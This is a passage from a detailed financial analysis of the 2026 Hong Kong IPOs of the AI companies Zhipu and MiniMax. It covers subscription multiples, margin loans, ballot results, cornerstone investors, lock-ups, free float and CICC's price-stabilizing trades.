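| Value at the offer price | HK$252.1 billion | HK$384.8 billion |
| Public shares after the clawback | 7,483,900 | 5,077,920 |
| Shares applied for, as a multiple of the final public shares | 290 | 459 |

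Zhipu's results also list the number of applications for each of the 40 permitted quantities, from 100 shares to 935,500, which allows an independent check. Multiplying each quantity by its number of applications and adding the products gives 2,169,357,600 shares. Dividing that total by 1,871,000 again gives 1,159.46.

The last row of the table is a better guide to an applicant's chances because it is based on the number of shares the public received. Zhipu's applicants as a group got one share for every 290 they ordered, and MiniMax's got one for every 459.

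The public applied for almost five times as many shares as Zhipu had in total after its listing (440 million), and seven and a half times as many as MiniMax had (309 million).

### Why the orders were so large

The public portion was initially 5% of each offering, worth HK$217 million at Zhipu and HK$209 million at MiniMax. Oversubscription is measured against this initial portion, so a smaller portion gives a larger multiple. If Zhipu had started with 10%, the same orders would have given a multiple of about 580.

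Applicants also had a reason to order far more than they wanted. An investor who wanted HK$12,000 of Zhipu shares and expected heavy demand would probably receive nothing by ordering that amount, so the investor would order HK$1 million or more and count on receiving a small part of it. When many people do this, the oversubscription multiple rises, which gives later applicants even more reason to inflate their orders.

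Brokers offered margin loans, which let investors apply for more shares than they could buy with their own cash. An investor with HK$100,000 could, for example, borrow HK$900,000 and apply for HK$1 million of shares. If the investor received only HK$11,620 of shares in the ballot, they would pay for them with their own cash and return the loan. The main cost would be a few days' interest and fees. The investor would also have to pay for an unexpectedly large allotment, but with demand this strong, hardly anyone faced that risk.

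How much cash an applicant needed depended on the route. MiniMax accepted only electronic applications and offered two ways to make them:

- Investors who wanted a share certificate in their own name could use the HK eIPO White Form website. They had to pay the full amount when they applied, so an order for 100,000 shares required HK$16.7 million.
- Investors who wanted the shares in a brokerage account could apply through a broker connected to the exchange's clearing house. The broker decided how much money they had to put up in advance, within the limits of Hong Kong law.

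The brokers did not have to deposit the full value of their customers' orders either. Since late 2023, new listings have gone through FINI, an electronic platform run by the exchange. FINI caps each broker's deposit at roughly the value of all the shares that the public could receive, which was about HK$838 million for MiniMax. A broker with HK$50 billion of MiniMax orders would have had to deposit less than 2% of their value.

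These rules explain how two offerings with overlapping application periods could together attract HK$637 billion in applications without anyone having to move that much money. Brokers also got their deposits back quickly. The clearing house had returned those for Zhipu by January 7, two days after applications closed.

Each investor could make only one application per offering, for no more than half of the initial public shares. The limit was 935,500 shares at Zhipu, worth HK$108.7 million, and 634,740 at MiniMax, worth HK$104.7 million. Each application at the limit therefore added 0.5 to the subscription multiple. Zhipu received 291 of these, which contributed about 145 to its total multiple of 1,159.

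### Margin figures and conflicting multiples

When MiniMax's applications closed on January 6, Jiemian reported that the public portion was 1,209 times subscribed and that margin loans had passed HK$253.3 billion. The figures came from Futu Securities, a broker and one of MiniMax's underwriters.

The multiple of 1,209 is HK$253.3 billion divided by HK$209.46 million, the value of MiniMax's initial public shares at the top price. It therefore seems to include only orders that investors placed with borrowed money.

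The final total was HK$131.5 billion higher. Investors' own cash must account for some of the difference. The rest could be loans from brokers outside Futu's count, or loans made shortly before the deadline. If the HK$253.3 billion was accurate, borrowing financed at least 66% of the value of MiniMax's applications. The similarity between the HK$253.3 billion and Zhipu's total of HK$252.1 billion is a coincidence.

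Other multiples also circulated in the press, and comparing them with the final figures suggests where they came from:

- **1,164** is 0.4% above Zhipu's final multiple. If it refers to Zhipu, it may include applications that later proved invalid.
- **1,248** would mean about HK$261 billion of MiniMax orders. That is only slightly more than Futu's total, so it was probably another count of margin loans.
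- **1,830** would mean about HK$383 billion of MiniMax orders, which is close enough to the final total to be a rounded version of it.

Newspapers and exchange filings also count oversubscription differently. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in November, in *新股IPO丨一微科技一手中籤率50.01%*, that the chip company Amicro was oversubscribed 12.95 times and the memory maker HOSIN 1.37 times. The companies' allotment announcements give 13.95 and 2.37. The newspaper's figures are lower by one because it counts only the demand in excess of the available shares. This makes no practical difference for Zhipu or MiniMax, but it makes HOSIN's demand look 42% smaller.

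### Who applied

Zhipu received 204,871 valid applications, slightly fewer than the roughly 206,000 reported in the press. The average application was for 10,589 shares, worth HK$1.23 million.

Very few applicants ordered close to that average. Almost half, 92,859, applied for a single board lot of 100 shares, and more than half applied for no more than 200. The median application was therefore worth HK$23,240, about one-fiftieth of the average. The 14,826 largest applications, 7% of the total, accounted for 76% of the shares ordered. The single-lot applications totaled 9.3 million shares, or 0.4% of demand.

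If every applicant had asked for one lot, Zhipu's public portion would have been about 11 times subscribed. That would still have triggered a clawback, but only to 10% of the offering. The larger orders raised the public portion to 20%, so they increased the number of shares available to small applicants while also competing for them.

The press figure of about 420,000 applicants for MiniMax is less certain and may predate the close of applications. If it is correct, the average application was for about 5,550 shares, or HK$916,000. A higher final count would lower that average. On the press figure, MiniMax had about twice as many applicants as Zhipu, and their average order was worth about a quarter less.

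MiniMax's smallest application cost less than a third as much as Zhipu's, which may have helped it attract more applicants. Smaller lots also let MiniMax divide its shares among more investors. It had 253,896 lots for the public, compared with Zhipu's 74,839, although the two companies' public shares were worth about the same in total.

### How the ballot divided the shares

Hong Kong offerings divide public applications into two pools, each of which gets half of the public shares. Pool A is for applications worth up to HK$5 million, excluding fees, and Pool B is for larger ones. The split is meant to keep a few very large orders from taking nearly all the public shares.

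At Zhipu, 190,045 applicants in Pool A competed for 3,742,000 shares, and 14,826 applicants in Pool B competed for 3,741,900. In Pool A, 36,081 applicants, or 19%, received shares. Everyone in Pool B received shares, an average of 252 each. Pool B applicants received more shares per person but a smaller fraction of what they had ordered. They got one share for every 440 ordered, compared with one for every 140 in Pool A.

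When there are too few lots to go round, a ballot decides which applicants receive one. Everyone who applied for the same number of shares has the same chance. Zhipu's results for some of the quantities were:

| Shares applied for | Value of the order (HK$) | Applications | Result | Average shares received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11,620 | 92,859 | 5% chance of 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 116,200 | 10,763 | 18% chance of 100 | 18 |
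| 10,000 | 1.16 million | 7,925 | 62% chance of 100 | 62 |
| 20,000 | 2.32 million | 5,297 | 100 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 4.65 million | 2,914 | 100, and a 32% chance of 100 more | 132 |
| 50,000 | 5.81 million | 6,994 | 100, and a 50% chance of 100 more | 150 |
| 100,000 | 11.62 million | 2,340 | 200, and a 43% chance of 100 more | 243 |
| 935,500 | 108.7 million | 291 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Larger orders were more likely to receive shares, but each increase in size helped less. An order for 1,000 shares cost ten times as much as an order for 100 but was only about three and a half times as likely to succeed. To be sure of one lot, an investor had to apply for 20,000 shares, which cost HK$2.35 million with fees. Investors who ordered the maximum received HK$151,060 of shares each, or 0.14% of what they had ordered.

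This pattern also explains why almost half of Pool B applicants ordered 50,000 shares, the smallest quantity in the pool. They received 0.30% of their order on average, the pool's best rate.

A MiniMax investor also had to apply for 200 lots to be certain of receiving one, according to etnet. MiniMax's lots were smaller, so this meant applying for 4,000 shares, or HK$666,656, less than a third of the sum needed at Zhipu. The guaranteed lot held only HK$3,300 of shares.

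For an application of one lot, the comparison is as follows:

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in one lot | 100 | 20 |
| Payment with fees | HK$11,737.19 | HK$3,333.28 |
| Chance of receiving the lot | 5% | 2.81% |
| Applicants per successful applicant | 20 | 36 |
| Average value of shares received per applicant | HK$581 | HK$93 |

Applicants for MiniMax shares had lower odds than Zhipu applicants, mainly because demand was greater relative to the final number of public shares. The two ballots favoured small investors to a similar degree. An order for one lot had a 5% chance of success at Zhipu, about 14 times the 0.34% rate for all orders together, and a 2.81% chance at MiniMax, about 13 times the overall rate of 0.22%.

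Banks can run the ballot differently. The software company Beijing Haizhi Technology Group, which listed in February 2026, gave Pool A applicants almost the same fraction of their orders on average, whatever the order size. Of the 82,364 people who applied for one lot, 50 received it, a rate of 0.06%. An applicant for 500 lots had a 30% chance of receiving one lot, about 500 times as high.

Haizhi's oversubscription multiple was 4.4 times Zhipu's, but a one-lot applicant's chance of receiving shares was about 80 times lower. Haizhi's allocation method would have given a one-lot applicant for Zhipu a 0.7% chance instead of 5%. The chance for one lot therefore depends on the choice of which applicants to favour as well as on demand.

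### What other listings suggest about the multiples

Haizhi's multiple was 5,065.06, almost three times MiniMax's, although the public applied for about the same amount of shares in each, HK$384.2 billion in Haizhi's case. The multiples differed because Haizhi's public portion was smaller. Before the clawback, it was worth HK$76 million, compared with HK$209 million at MiniMax.

The largest permitted order also costs less when the public portion is smaller. At Haizhi the limit was HK$37.9 million, about a third of Zhipu's, and 2,013 applicants ordered that amount. Their orders account for a fifth of Haizhi's oversubscription multiple, but 17% of these applicants received no shares.

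In June the robotics company Seer (仙工智能) had an even higher multiple, 5,934.56 according to its allotment announcement, on an initial public portion worth only HK$53 million. Its orders came to HK$316 billion, less than MiniMax's. The table also includes three offerings with much weaker demand. One is that of Ligent, a maker of optical communications equipment, whose figures come from its September announcement. The table's application count for MiniMax is the uncertain press figure.

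| Company and month of listing | Multiple | Initial public shares (HK$ million) | Total applied for (HK$ billion) | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu, January | 1,159.46 | 217 | 252.1 | 204,871 |
| MiniMax, January | 1,837.17 | 209 | 384.8 | About 420,000 |
| Haizhi, February | 5,065.06 | 76 | 384.2 | 232,258 |
| Seer, June | 5,934.56 | 53 | 316.5 | 222,966 |
| Ligent, September | 35.16 | 567 | 19.9 | 37,594 |
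| Amicro, November | 13.95 | 35 | 0.5 | 5,778 |
| HOSIN, November | 2.37 | 107 | 0.3 | 4,625 |

Zhipu, Haizhi and Seer drew similar numbers of applicants, although Seer's oversubscription multiple was five times Zhipu's. Chan (2026), in *China's Momenta IPO oversubscribed 414 times as Hong Kong listings pack calendar*, reports nearly 210,000 orders for the self-driving company Momenta's US$751 million offering in July. Momenta attracted about as many people as Zhipu, with a multiple roughly a third as high. The multiple is therefore a poor way to rank popular offerings by public interest.

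The oversubscription multiple does separate popular offerings from unpopular ones. A small public portion is not enough to create a huge multiple. Amicro, which listed under Chapter 18C as Zhipu and MiniMax did, had the smallest initial public portion in the table but no huge multiple. It received fewer than 6,000 applications, with an average value of about HK$86,000. Zhipu's orders were about 500 times as large in total, and adjusting for the size of the public portion would not remove that gap.

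The cost of a lot can keep small investors away from a company that institutions want. Chan (2026), in *Zhongji sets highest subscription threshold in Hong Kong IPO history*, reports that the optical equipment maker Zhongji Innolight set a record for the most expensive minimum application in a Hong Kong IPO. One lot cost about HK$49,000 before fees, more than four times as much as a lot of Zhipu. 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨中際旭創公開發售超購15.84倍* reports 62,700 applicants, none of whom ordered the maximum amount, and a 70% chance of receiving one lot.

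Zhongji's low oversubscription multiple also reflects the size of its offering. The company sold about HK$53.4 billion of shares, so 1% of the offering was worth more than twice Zhipu's or MiniMax's initial public portion. Demand that would have produced a multiple in the hundreds at either company could raise Zhongji's only slightly.

A high public multiple also does not mean that professional investors are equally eager. In December, public investors applied for 2,543 times the shares initially set aside for them in the offering of 微亿智造 (Weiyi Zhizao), while institutions ordered only 1.32 times theirs, according to *微亿智造：香港公开发售获2543.07倍认购，最终发售价12.07港元* (2026) from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Public applicants could order with borrowed money and expect to receive very few shares, so their orders reflect hopes for a quick gain more than how much stock they would hold at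 that price.

The oversubscription multiple was a poor guide to MiniMax's longer-term share price. 东方财富网's *MINIMAX，跌破发行价* (2026) reports that the shares fell below the HK$165 offer price during trading on October 22, nine months after the listing. Investors could then buy them in the market, without a ballot, for less than the price at which the public had ordered HK$385 billion of shares in January.

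## Institutional orders, cornerstone investors and lock-ups

Institutions ordered 15.28 times the shares Zhipu had initially set aside for them and 36.76 times the shares MiniMax had. Cornerstone investors had already secured most of these shares, with 11 committing HK$2.98 billion to Zhipu and 14 committing about HK$2.72 billion to MiniMax. They agreed not to sell for six months, and most pre-IPO shareholders could not sell either. On the first day, only about 3% to 4% of Zhipu's shares and probably 4% to 6% of MiniMax's could be traded.

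### What the institutional multiples measure

Like the public multiples, the institutional multiples are measured against the number of shares initially set aside for that part of the offering. The official institutional figures appear to include the cornerstone investors, whose allotments were guaranteed. Excluding them gives a better idea of how hard it was for other institutions to get shares.

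| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial international shares | 35,548,500 | 24,119,740 |
| Subscription multiple | 15.28 | 36.76 |
| Shares ordered | 543 million | 887 million |
| Value at the offer price | HK$63.1 billion | HK$146.3 billion |
| Cornerstone shares | 25,681,600 | 16,504,040 |
| Shares for other institutions, with over-allocated shares | 9,866,900 | 11,995,280 |
| Other institutions' orders, as a multiple of those shares | 52 | 73 |

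The last figure for MiniMax agrees with press reports. PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*, citing Bloomberg, puts institutional demand at more than 70 times the available shares, excluding cornerstone allotments, and TMTPost (2026) gives the same figure. The multiples of 36.76 and "more than 70" therefore seem to describe the same orders.

MiniMax had stronger institutional demand than Zhipu. Its official subscription multiple was 2.4 times Zhipu's, or about 1.4 times excluding cornerstone investors.

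### Why institutional orders are softer evidence

In its timetable, MiniMax promised to publish "the level of applications" in the public offering but only "the level of indication of interest" in the international one. A public application is binding, and the applicant must pay for any shares received in the ballot. Institutions pay no deposit and can usually reduce or withdraw their orders until the banks allot the shares.

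Institutions therefore had at least as much reason as public applicants to inflate their orders, and MiniMax's order book suggests that many did. PE Insights reports more than 460 bids. Excluding the cornerstone investors, the orders totalled about HK$143.6 billion, or roughly HK$312 million (US$40 million) per bid. The cornerstone investors, who were contractually bound to pay in full, committed an average of US$25 million each. The typical fund in the order book is unlikely to have wanted more MiniMax stock than the typical cornerstone investor did.

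Neither the public nor the institutional multiple therefore measures how much stock investors wanted to keep. Unlike in the public ballot, though, the banks choose which institutions get shares, so they can give less to a fund they suspect of padding its order or planning to sell at once.

MiniMax closed its order book a day early, at 5 p.m. local time in each region, according to Bloomberg. This suggests that the banks already had more orders than they needed. An early close can also pressure undecided funds.

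Most of the shares Zhipu allotted to institutions went to a few buyers. Of the 221 it reported, the five largest received 22.4 million shares and the 25 largest received 31.2 million. The other 196 shared about 4.4 million, an average of 22,000 shares or HK$2.6 million each. Most of these allotments were too small to matter much to a large fund, which could easily sell the shares but had to buy more in the market if it wanted a significant holding.

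### The cornerstone investors

A cornerstone investor accepts a lock-up on its shares in exchange for a guaranteed allotment. The company can be more confident that its offering will succeed, and well-known investors named in the prospectus may attract other buyers. The guarantee was valuable in these two offerings because other institutions received less than 2% of the shares they ordered.

The amounts for Zhipu below are final allotments multiplied by the offer price.

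| Zhipu cornerstone investor | Type | HK$ million | Share of offering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSC International Investment Fund (for its Qizhi portfolio)* | Investment fund | 1,392.8 | 32.0% |
| WT Asset Management | Asset manager | 349.4 | 8.0% |
| GF Fund (廣發基金) | Fund manager | 326.8 | 7.5% |
| Taikang Life | Insurer | 233.4 | 5.4% |
| Perseverance Asset Management | Asset manager | 225.6 | 5.2% |
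| 3W Fund | Investment fund | 140.0 | 3.2% |
| Optimas Capital | Asset manager | 77.8 | 1.8% |
| Wusong (霧凇) | Investment firm | 75.0 | 1.7% |
| Shanghai Gaoyi, through a CICC company | Asset manager | 70.0 | 1.6% |
| JinYi Capital Multi-Strategy Fund* | Investment fund | 54.5 | 1.3% |
| Luster LightTech International (凌雲光)* | Technology company | 38.9 | 0.9% |
| **Total** | | **2,984.2** | **68.6%** |

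An asterisk marks an existing shareholder or a close associate of one. At Zhipu, the three marked investors supplied HK$1.49 billion, half of the cornerstone money. JSC supplied nearly all of that amount and took almost a third of the offering. Luster was also a Zhipu customer.

MiniMax's investors committed amounts in US dollars. The Hong Kong dollar figures are based on the share numbers the company estimated in its prospectus at HK$165 a share, and the percentages are of the 29.2 million shares sold at listing.

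| MiniMax cornerstone investor | Type | US$ million | HK$ million | Share of offering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Sovereign wealth fund | 65 | 505.7 | 10.5% |
| Aspex Master Fund* | Investment fund | 35 | 272.3 | 5.7% |
| Boyu* | Investment firm | 35 | 272.3 | 5.7% |
| Janchor Funds* | Investment funds | 35 | 272.3 | 5.7% |
| Alisoft China* | Alibaba subsidiary | 30 | 233.4 | 4.8% |
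| Perseverance Asset Management | Asset manager | 25 | 194.5 | 4.0% |
| Mirae Asset Securities | Securities firm | 20 | 155.6 | 3.2% |
| Taikang Life | Insurer | 20 | 155.6 | 3.2% |
| China Universal (HK) | Asset manager | 15 | 116.7 | 2.4% |
| Eastspring | Asset manager | 15 | 116.7 | 2.4% |
| IDG Breyer Fund* | Venture fund | 15 | 116.7 | 2.4% |
| Martis Fund | Investment fund | 15 | 116.7 | 2.4% |
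| MPC VII* | Venture fund | 15 | 116.7 | 2.4% |
| E Fund Management | Fund manager | 10 | 77.8 | 1.6% |
| **Total** | | **350** | **2,723.2** | **56.5%** |

The total matches the HK$2.72 billion in KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*, which appeared before MiniMax announced its allotments. The final share numbers could differ slightly because they depended on the exchange rate and because the cornerstone agreements allowed the banks to reduce each investor's shares if the clawback left too few for institutions. A reduction was probably unnecessary, since enlarging the offering had replaced almost all the shares that institutions lost.

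The cornerstone investors' share of MiniMax's offering depends on which shares are counted:

- Original offering: 16,504,040 ÷ 25,389,220 = 65.0%
- Offering at listing: 16,504,040 ÷ 29,197,600 = 56.5%
- Offering with over-allotment shares: 16,504,040 ÷ 33,577,240 = 49.2%

Zhipu's figure falls from 68.6% at listing to 59.7% when the over-allotment shares are included. Comparing MiniMax's 65% with Zhipu's 68.6% would make the two offerings look more alike than they were when trading began.

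Existing shareholders and their associates provided US$165 million of MiniMax's cornerstone money, or 47%, close to the proportion at Zhipu. Cornerstone investors without such ties put about HK$1.50 billion into Zhipu and HK$1.44 billion into MiniMax. Perseverance and Taikang Life invested in both companies.

A purchase by an existing shareholder is weaker evidence that the price is fair than a purchase by a new investor. The existing shareholder already knows the company, but it also benefits if a successful IPO raises the value of its older shares. The clearest case is JSC, the largest buyer in Zhipu's offering. JSC and its associates held 33.2 million Zhipu shares at listing, of which only 12.0 million came from the offering.

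MiniMax's cornerstone group relied less on any one investor than Zhipu's did and was more international. Its largest member took about a tenth of the offering, and the group included investors from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and South Korea.

### Who was allowed to buy

Hong Kong's Rule 10.04 normally restricts existing shareholders from buying in an IPO, because a company might favour them over new investors. The exchange gave both companies waivers. One condition of Zhipu's waiver was that existing shareholders received no preferential treatment apart from the guaranteed allotment that every cornerstone investor had.

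Mainland Chinese investors cannot subscribe directly for shares in a Hong Kong IPO, but some took part through a derivative called a total return swap. It works as follows:

1. The investor places an order with a mainland securities firm and pays the full value of the position.
2. The firm's Hong Kong affiliate buys the shares in the IPO.
3. The affiliate passes the shares' gains and losses back to the investor, less fees.
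4. When the swap ends, the affiliate sells the shares in the market and the investor receives the proceeds in cash.

In these swaps, the affiliate remains the legal owner of the shares. Shanghai Gaoyi made its cornerstone investment through such a swap with an affiliate of CICC, Zhipu's sponsor. Including that investment, affiliates of CICC, Huatai and Guotai Junan received about 950,000 Zhipu shares through swaps, or 2.5% of the offering. A small part was for clients outside the mainland. The exchange had to consent to these allotments because the buyers belonged to the same groups as banks selling the shares.

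American investors faced different rules at the two companies. MiniMax used two exemptions that let a company sell shares without registering them with US regulators. Regulation S exempts sales made outside the United States, and Rule 144A allows resale to "qualified institutional buyers", generally institutions with at least US$100 million invested in securities.

Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) offered its shares only under Regulation S and also excluded US persons as defined in 31 CFR 850.229. That section is part of the regulations that carry out Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed in 2023. The regulations ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require others to be reported to the US Treasury.

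The extra restriction mattered because the two sets of regulations define a US person differently. For individuals, the Regulation S definition is based mainly on residence, so an American citizen living in Hong Kong can often take part in a local share sale. The investment regulations cover US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as companies organised under US law and their foreign branches. Zhipu's wording therefore excluded American citizens in Hong Kong from both parts of the offering.

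Zhipu was also on the Entity List, which names organisations that need special permission from the US Commerce Department to receive American technology. The department added the company in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The list restricts exports, such as sales of advanced chips, but not share purchases, so it did not itself require Zhipu to turn away American investors, although it probably made the company and its banks more cautious.

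The investment regulations can apply to a Chinese AI developer whether or not it is on the Entity List, so American buyers had to consider whether buying MiniMax shares was legal even though the company was not on the list. The regulations have an exception for publicly traded securities, which may have allowed Americans to buy either company's shares on the exchange after listing.

Rule 144A widened MiniMax's pool of possible buyers, but there is little evidence of how much American funds bought. PE Insights names GIC of Singapore, Norges Bank Investment Management of Norway, and the British firms Baillie Gifford and Schroders among the buyers, none of them American. It also reports that sovereign wealth funds and long-only managers, which buy shares to hold and do not bet on falling prices, took most of the stock available to institutions.

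### The lock-ups

Lock-ups keep insiders from selling as soon as trading begins, when other investors still know much less about the company. Rule 18C.14 imposes them on founders, executives and key researchers, and on "pathfinder" investors, the experienced outside investors whose early backing helped the company qualify under Chapter 18C. Founders and other key people are locked up for 12 months at a Commercial Company and 24 months at a Pre-Commercial Company. For pathfinder investors, the periods are six months and 12 months.

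Mainland Chinese law bars everyone who owned Zhipu shares before the listing from selling them for 12 months afterward. Rule 18C.14 would have let Zhipu's pathfinder investors, Legend Capital and Meituan, sell their 44.3 million shares from July 2026, but the law extended the restriction to January 2027.

MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company, so this mainland law did not apply to its shares. The table gives the last day of each restriction as it stood at listing. MiniMax's dates are calculated from the standard periods.

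| Holder | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders, executives and key researchers | January 7, 2027 (Rule 18C.14 and Chinese law) | January 8, 2028 (Rule 18C.14) |
| Pathfinder investors | January 7, 2027 (Chinese law) | January 8, 2027 (Rule 18C.14) |
| Other existing shareholders | January 7, 2027 (Chinese law) | Depends on their agreements with the company or banks |
| Cornerstone investors, for shares bought in the IPO | July 7, 2026 (contract) | July 8, 2026 (contract) |

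MiniMax's move to the Commercial Company grade in March 2026 may have shortened two of its lock-up periods. On the Commercial Company schedule, they would end on January 8, 2027, for founders and other key people and on July 8, 2026, for pathfinder investors. The founder Yan Junjie had by far the largest holding under these lock-ups. etnet lists 74.1 million Class B shares and 5 million Class A shares for him on the listing date, about a quarter of the company.

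Zhipu's lock-up covered all 402.8 million shares that existed before the IPO. The founders, their holding companies and the employee share plans held 133.0 million of these shares. Of the 402.8 million, 224.5 million were unlisted and could not be traded in Hong Kong even after the lock-up unless the company converted them into H shares.

When the cornerstone lock-up ended in July, another 25.7 million Zhipu shares became available for sale. Until then, investors could trade at most 17.4 million of the 43.0 million shares sold in the IPO, so the supply rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. The restriction on a further 178.3 million older H shares is due to end on January 8, 2027.

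### How many shares could trade on the first day

Knowledge Atlas Technology put Zhipu's public float at 46.73% of the company. That figure covers every H share except the 10.0 million held by the controlling shareholders. Unlike the free float, it therefore includes shares that early and cornerstone investors could not sell.

Zhipu issued 37,419,500 new shares, or 8.5% of the company. Subtracting the 25,681,600 cornerstone shares leaves 11,737,900, which would have been the free float if every cornerstone investor had received its shares before trading began.

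The banks had allotted 5,612,900 more shares than Knowledge Atlas Technology had issued, and some buyers agreed to wait for delivery. The company later supplied them with the over-allotment shares but did not identify these buyers. The free float was 17,350,800 shares (11,737,900 + 5,612,900) if they were all cornerstone investors, because the other buyers would then have received their shares in full, and 11,737,900 if they were all other institutions.

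The higher estimate is more plausible. Cornerstone investors had little to lose by accepting late delivery, because they couldn't sell until July anyway. An ordinary fund that accepted it would have given up the chance to sell during the first month.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New shares at listing | 37,419,500 | 29,197,600 |
| Less cornerstone shares | 25,681,600 | 16,504,040 |
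| Low estimate of free float | 11,737,900 | 12,693,560 |
| Plus over-allocated shares | 5,612,900 | 4,379,640 |
| High estimate of free float | 17,350,800 | 17,073,200 |
| Free float as a share of the company | 2.7% to 3.9% | 4.1% to 5.5% |
| Value at the offer price | HK$1.36 billion to HK$2.02 billion | HK$2.09 billion to HK$2.82 billion |

MiniMax's terms ruled out delayed delivery to cornerstone investors. If its banks borrowed shares from an existing shareholder to cover the over-allocation, every buyer except the cornerstone investors could trade on the first day, and the high estimate of the free float applies. The free float was closer to the low estimate if other institutions agreed to receive their shares later.

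MiniMax's older shares are a larger source of uncertainty. About 199 million Class A shares existed before the offering, and the estimates assume that none of them could trade on the first day. Early investors usually agree to a lock-up of about six months, but no mainland law imposed one on all of MiniMax's early investors. If just 3% of the older shares had been free to trade, the low estimate would rise by about 6 million shares, or almost half.

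On these estimates, MiniMax's tradable shares were no scarcer than Zhipu's, and they were worth more at the offer price. Public investors held 43% to 64% of Zhipu's tradable shares, compared with 30% to 40% of MiniMax's, where institutions held the rest.

Both free floats were small for companies worth HK$51 billion, so modest orders could move prices. The night before trading began, Knowledge Atlas Technology warned investors that even small trades could move its share price sharply because a few shareholders held most of the H shares.

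## The over-allotment option and support for the share price

In both IPOs, the banks sold investors 15% more shares than the company issued at listing, and then had about four weeks to obtain the extra shares. CICC, the stabilizing manager for both companies, bought 722,600 Zhipu shares at or just below the offer price on Zhipu's first trading day. It later resold them for between HK$54 million and HK$105 million more than it had paid. It bought no MiniMax shares.

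### How selling extra shares supports the price

The arrangement has three steps:

1. Before trading begins, the manager allots up to 15% more shares than the company is issuing. This over-allocation gives the manager a short position, meaning that it owes investors shares it does not have.
2. The manager covers the gap for the time being. It can borrow shares, usually from a large existing shareholder, or find buyers who agree to wait for theirs.
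3. Within about 30 days, the manager obtains the missing shares. It can buy them in the market, or use the over-allotment option to make the company issue new ones at the offer price.

Suppose a company issues 100 million shares at HK$10 each, and the manager allots 115 million. The manager then owes 15 million shares, for which investors pay HK$150 million.

If the price falls, the manager can buy the 15 million shares for less than HK$150 million and keep the difference, so it has a reason to buy when other investors are selling. If the price rises to HK$15, buying the shares in the market would cost HK$225 million, a loss of HK$75 million. The option removes that risk by letting the manager buy the shares from the company for HK$150 million.

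The price can also dip and then recover. The manager might buy 3 million shares at HK$10 before the price climbs to HK$15. It can then deliver those shares to investors and take only the other 12 million from the company, or sell them at HK$15 and take all 15 million from the company. The table shows each outcome before fees.

| What happens | Bought in the market | New shares from the company | Manager's trading profit | Company raises |
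| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price falls, and the manager buys at HK$9 | 15 million | None | HK$15 million | HK$1,000 million |
| Price rises at once | None | 15 million | None | HK$1,150 million |
| Price dips, then rises; manager delivers the shares it bought | 3 million | 12 million | None | HK$1,120 million |
| Price dips, then rises; manager resells the shares it bought | 3 million | 15 million | HK$15 million | HK$1,150 million |

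MiniMax's offering followed the second row and Zhipu's the fourth.

### What Hong Kong's rules allow

Buying shares to hold up their price can count as market misconduct in Hong Kong. The *Securities and Futures (Price Stabilizing) Rules* (2002), made by the city's market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, exempt a manager that stays within set limits. The rules took effect in April 2003 and cover public offerings of at least HK$100 million.

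Only one manager may support the price, directly or through agents it is responsible for. It may buy shares only to prevent or limit a fall in the price. Buying can begin only once the shares start trading on the exchange, so the manager cannot buy in the informal "grey market" beforehand. For Zhipu and MiniMax, the buying period ended 30 days after public applications closed.

The manager can never pay more than the offer price for these purchases. After its first purchase, it also cannot pay more than it did then unless other investors have traded at a higher price. If the offer price is HK$10 and the manager first buys at HK$9.60, it cannot then bid HK$9.70 on the strength of its own purchases. Once other investors have traded at HK$9.80, it can pay up to HK$9.80. If they trade at HK$10.50, it can pay up to HK$10. The manager can therefore slow a fall or follow a recovery, but it cannot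 bid the price up ahead of other investors.

The rules do not oblige the manager to buy shares. In its *Consultation Conclusions on the draft Securities and Futures (Price Stabilizing) Rules* (2002), the SFC rejected a suggestion to make purchases compulsory after a price fall of a certain size. It wanted investors to understand that support was not guaranteed.

The SFC also expects managers not to over-allocate more shares than the option covers, according to *Stabilisation under the Securities and Futures Price Stabilising Rules* (2003), a guide by the law firm Charltons. A manager that follows this guidance never has to buy shares at a high market price to cover its short position.

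### Zhipu: buying at HK$116 and selling at HK$190 or more

CICC over-allocated 5,612,900 Zhipu shares, the full 15% rounded down to a whole number of board lots, and covered them through buyers who agreed to receive their shares later. Borrowing shares instead would probably have been difficult because all the existing shares were locked up.

On February 4, Knowledge Atlas Technology reported CICC's trades. CICC bought 722,600 shares at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20. Its last purchase was on January 8, the first day of trading, so it must have bought them all that day. It then sold the same number at HK$190.70 to HK$262.00. The last sale was on February 2, at HK$246.40. CICC exercised the option in full on February 4.

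These price ranges set limits on the gain:

- **Cost of the shares:** between 722,600 × HK$116.10 = HK$83.89 million and 722,600 × HK$116.20 = HK$83.97 million
- **Sale proceeds:** between 722,600 × HK$190.70 = HK$137.80 million and 722,600 × HK$262.00 = HK$189.32 million
- **Smallest possible gain:** HK$137.80 million − HK$83.97 million = HK$53.8 million
- **Largest possible gain:** HK$189.32 million − HK$83.89 million = HK$105.4 million

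The actual gain lies between these limits because CICC sold at several prices. Brokerage and levies at the standard rates would have reduced it by HK$2 million to HK$3 million. The smallest possible gain equals about 41% of the HK$130.4 million that Zhipu expected to pay for underwriting its main offering.

CICC took almost no risk to earn this money. It owed investors 5,612,900 shares at HK$116.20 each. If the price had fallen and stayed low, CICC could have delivered the 722,600 shares to some of those investors and broken even or made up to HK$72,260, before trading costs. Because the price rose, it could sell the 722,600 shares in the market and still buy all the shares it owed investors from the company at the offer price.

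If CICC had delivered the shares it bought, Zhipu would have issued only 4,890,300 over-allotment shares. Instead, Zhipu issued another 722,600 at HK$116.20 each, while CICC sold the same number for at least HK$190.70 each. Zhipu received an extra HK$84 million before fees, but its shareholders gave up about 0.16% of the company for much less than its market value.

### Was the resale allowed, and who kept the gain?

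The rules allow a manager to resell shares it bought to support the price. Charltons notes that these sales have no price limit and that the manager can make them after the support period ends.

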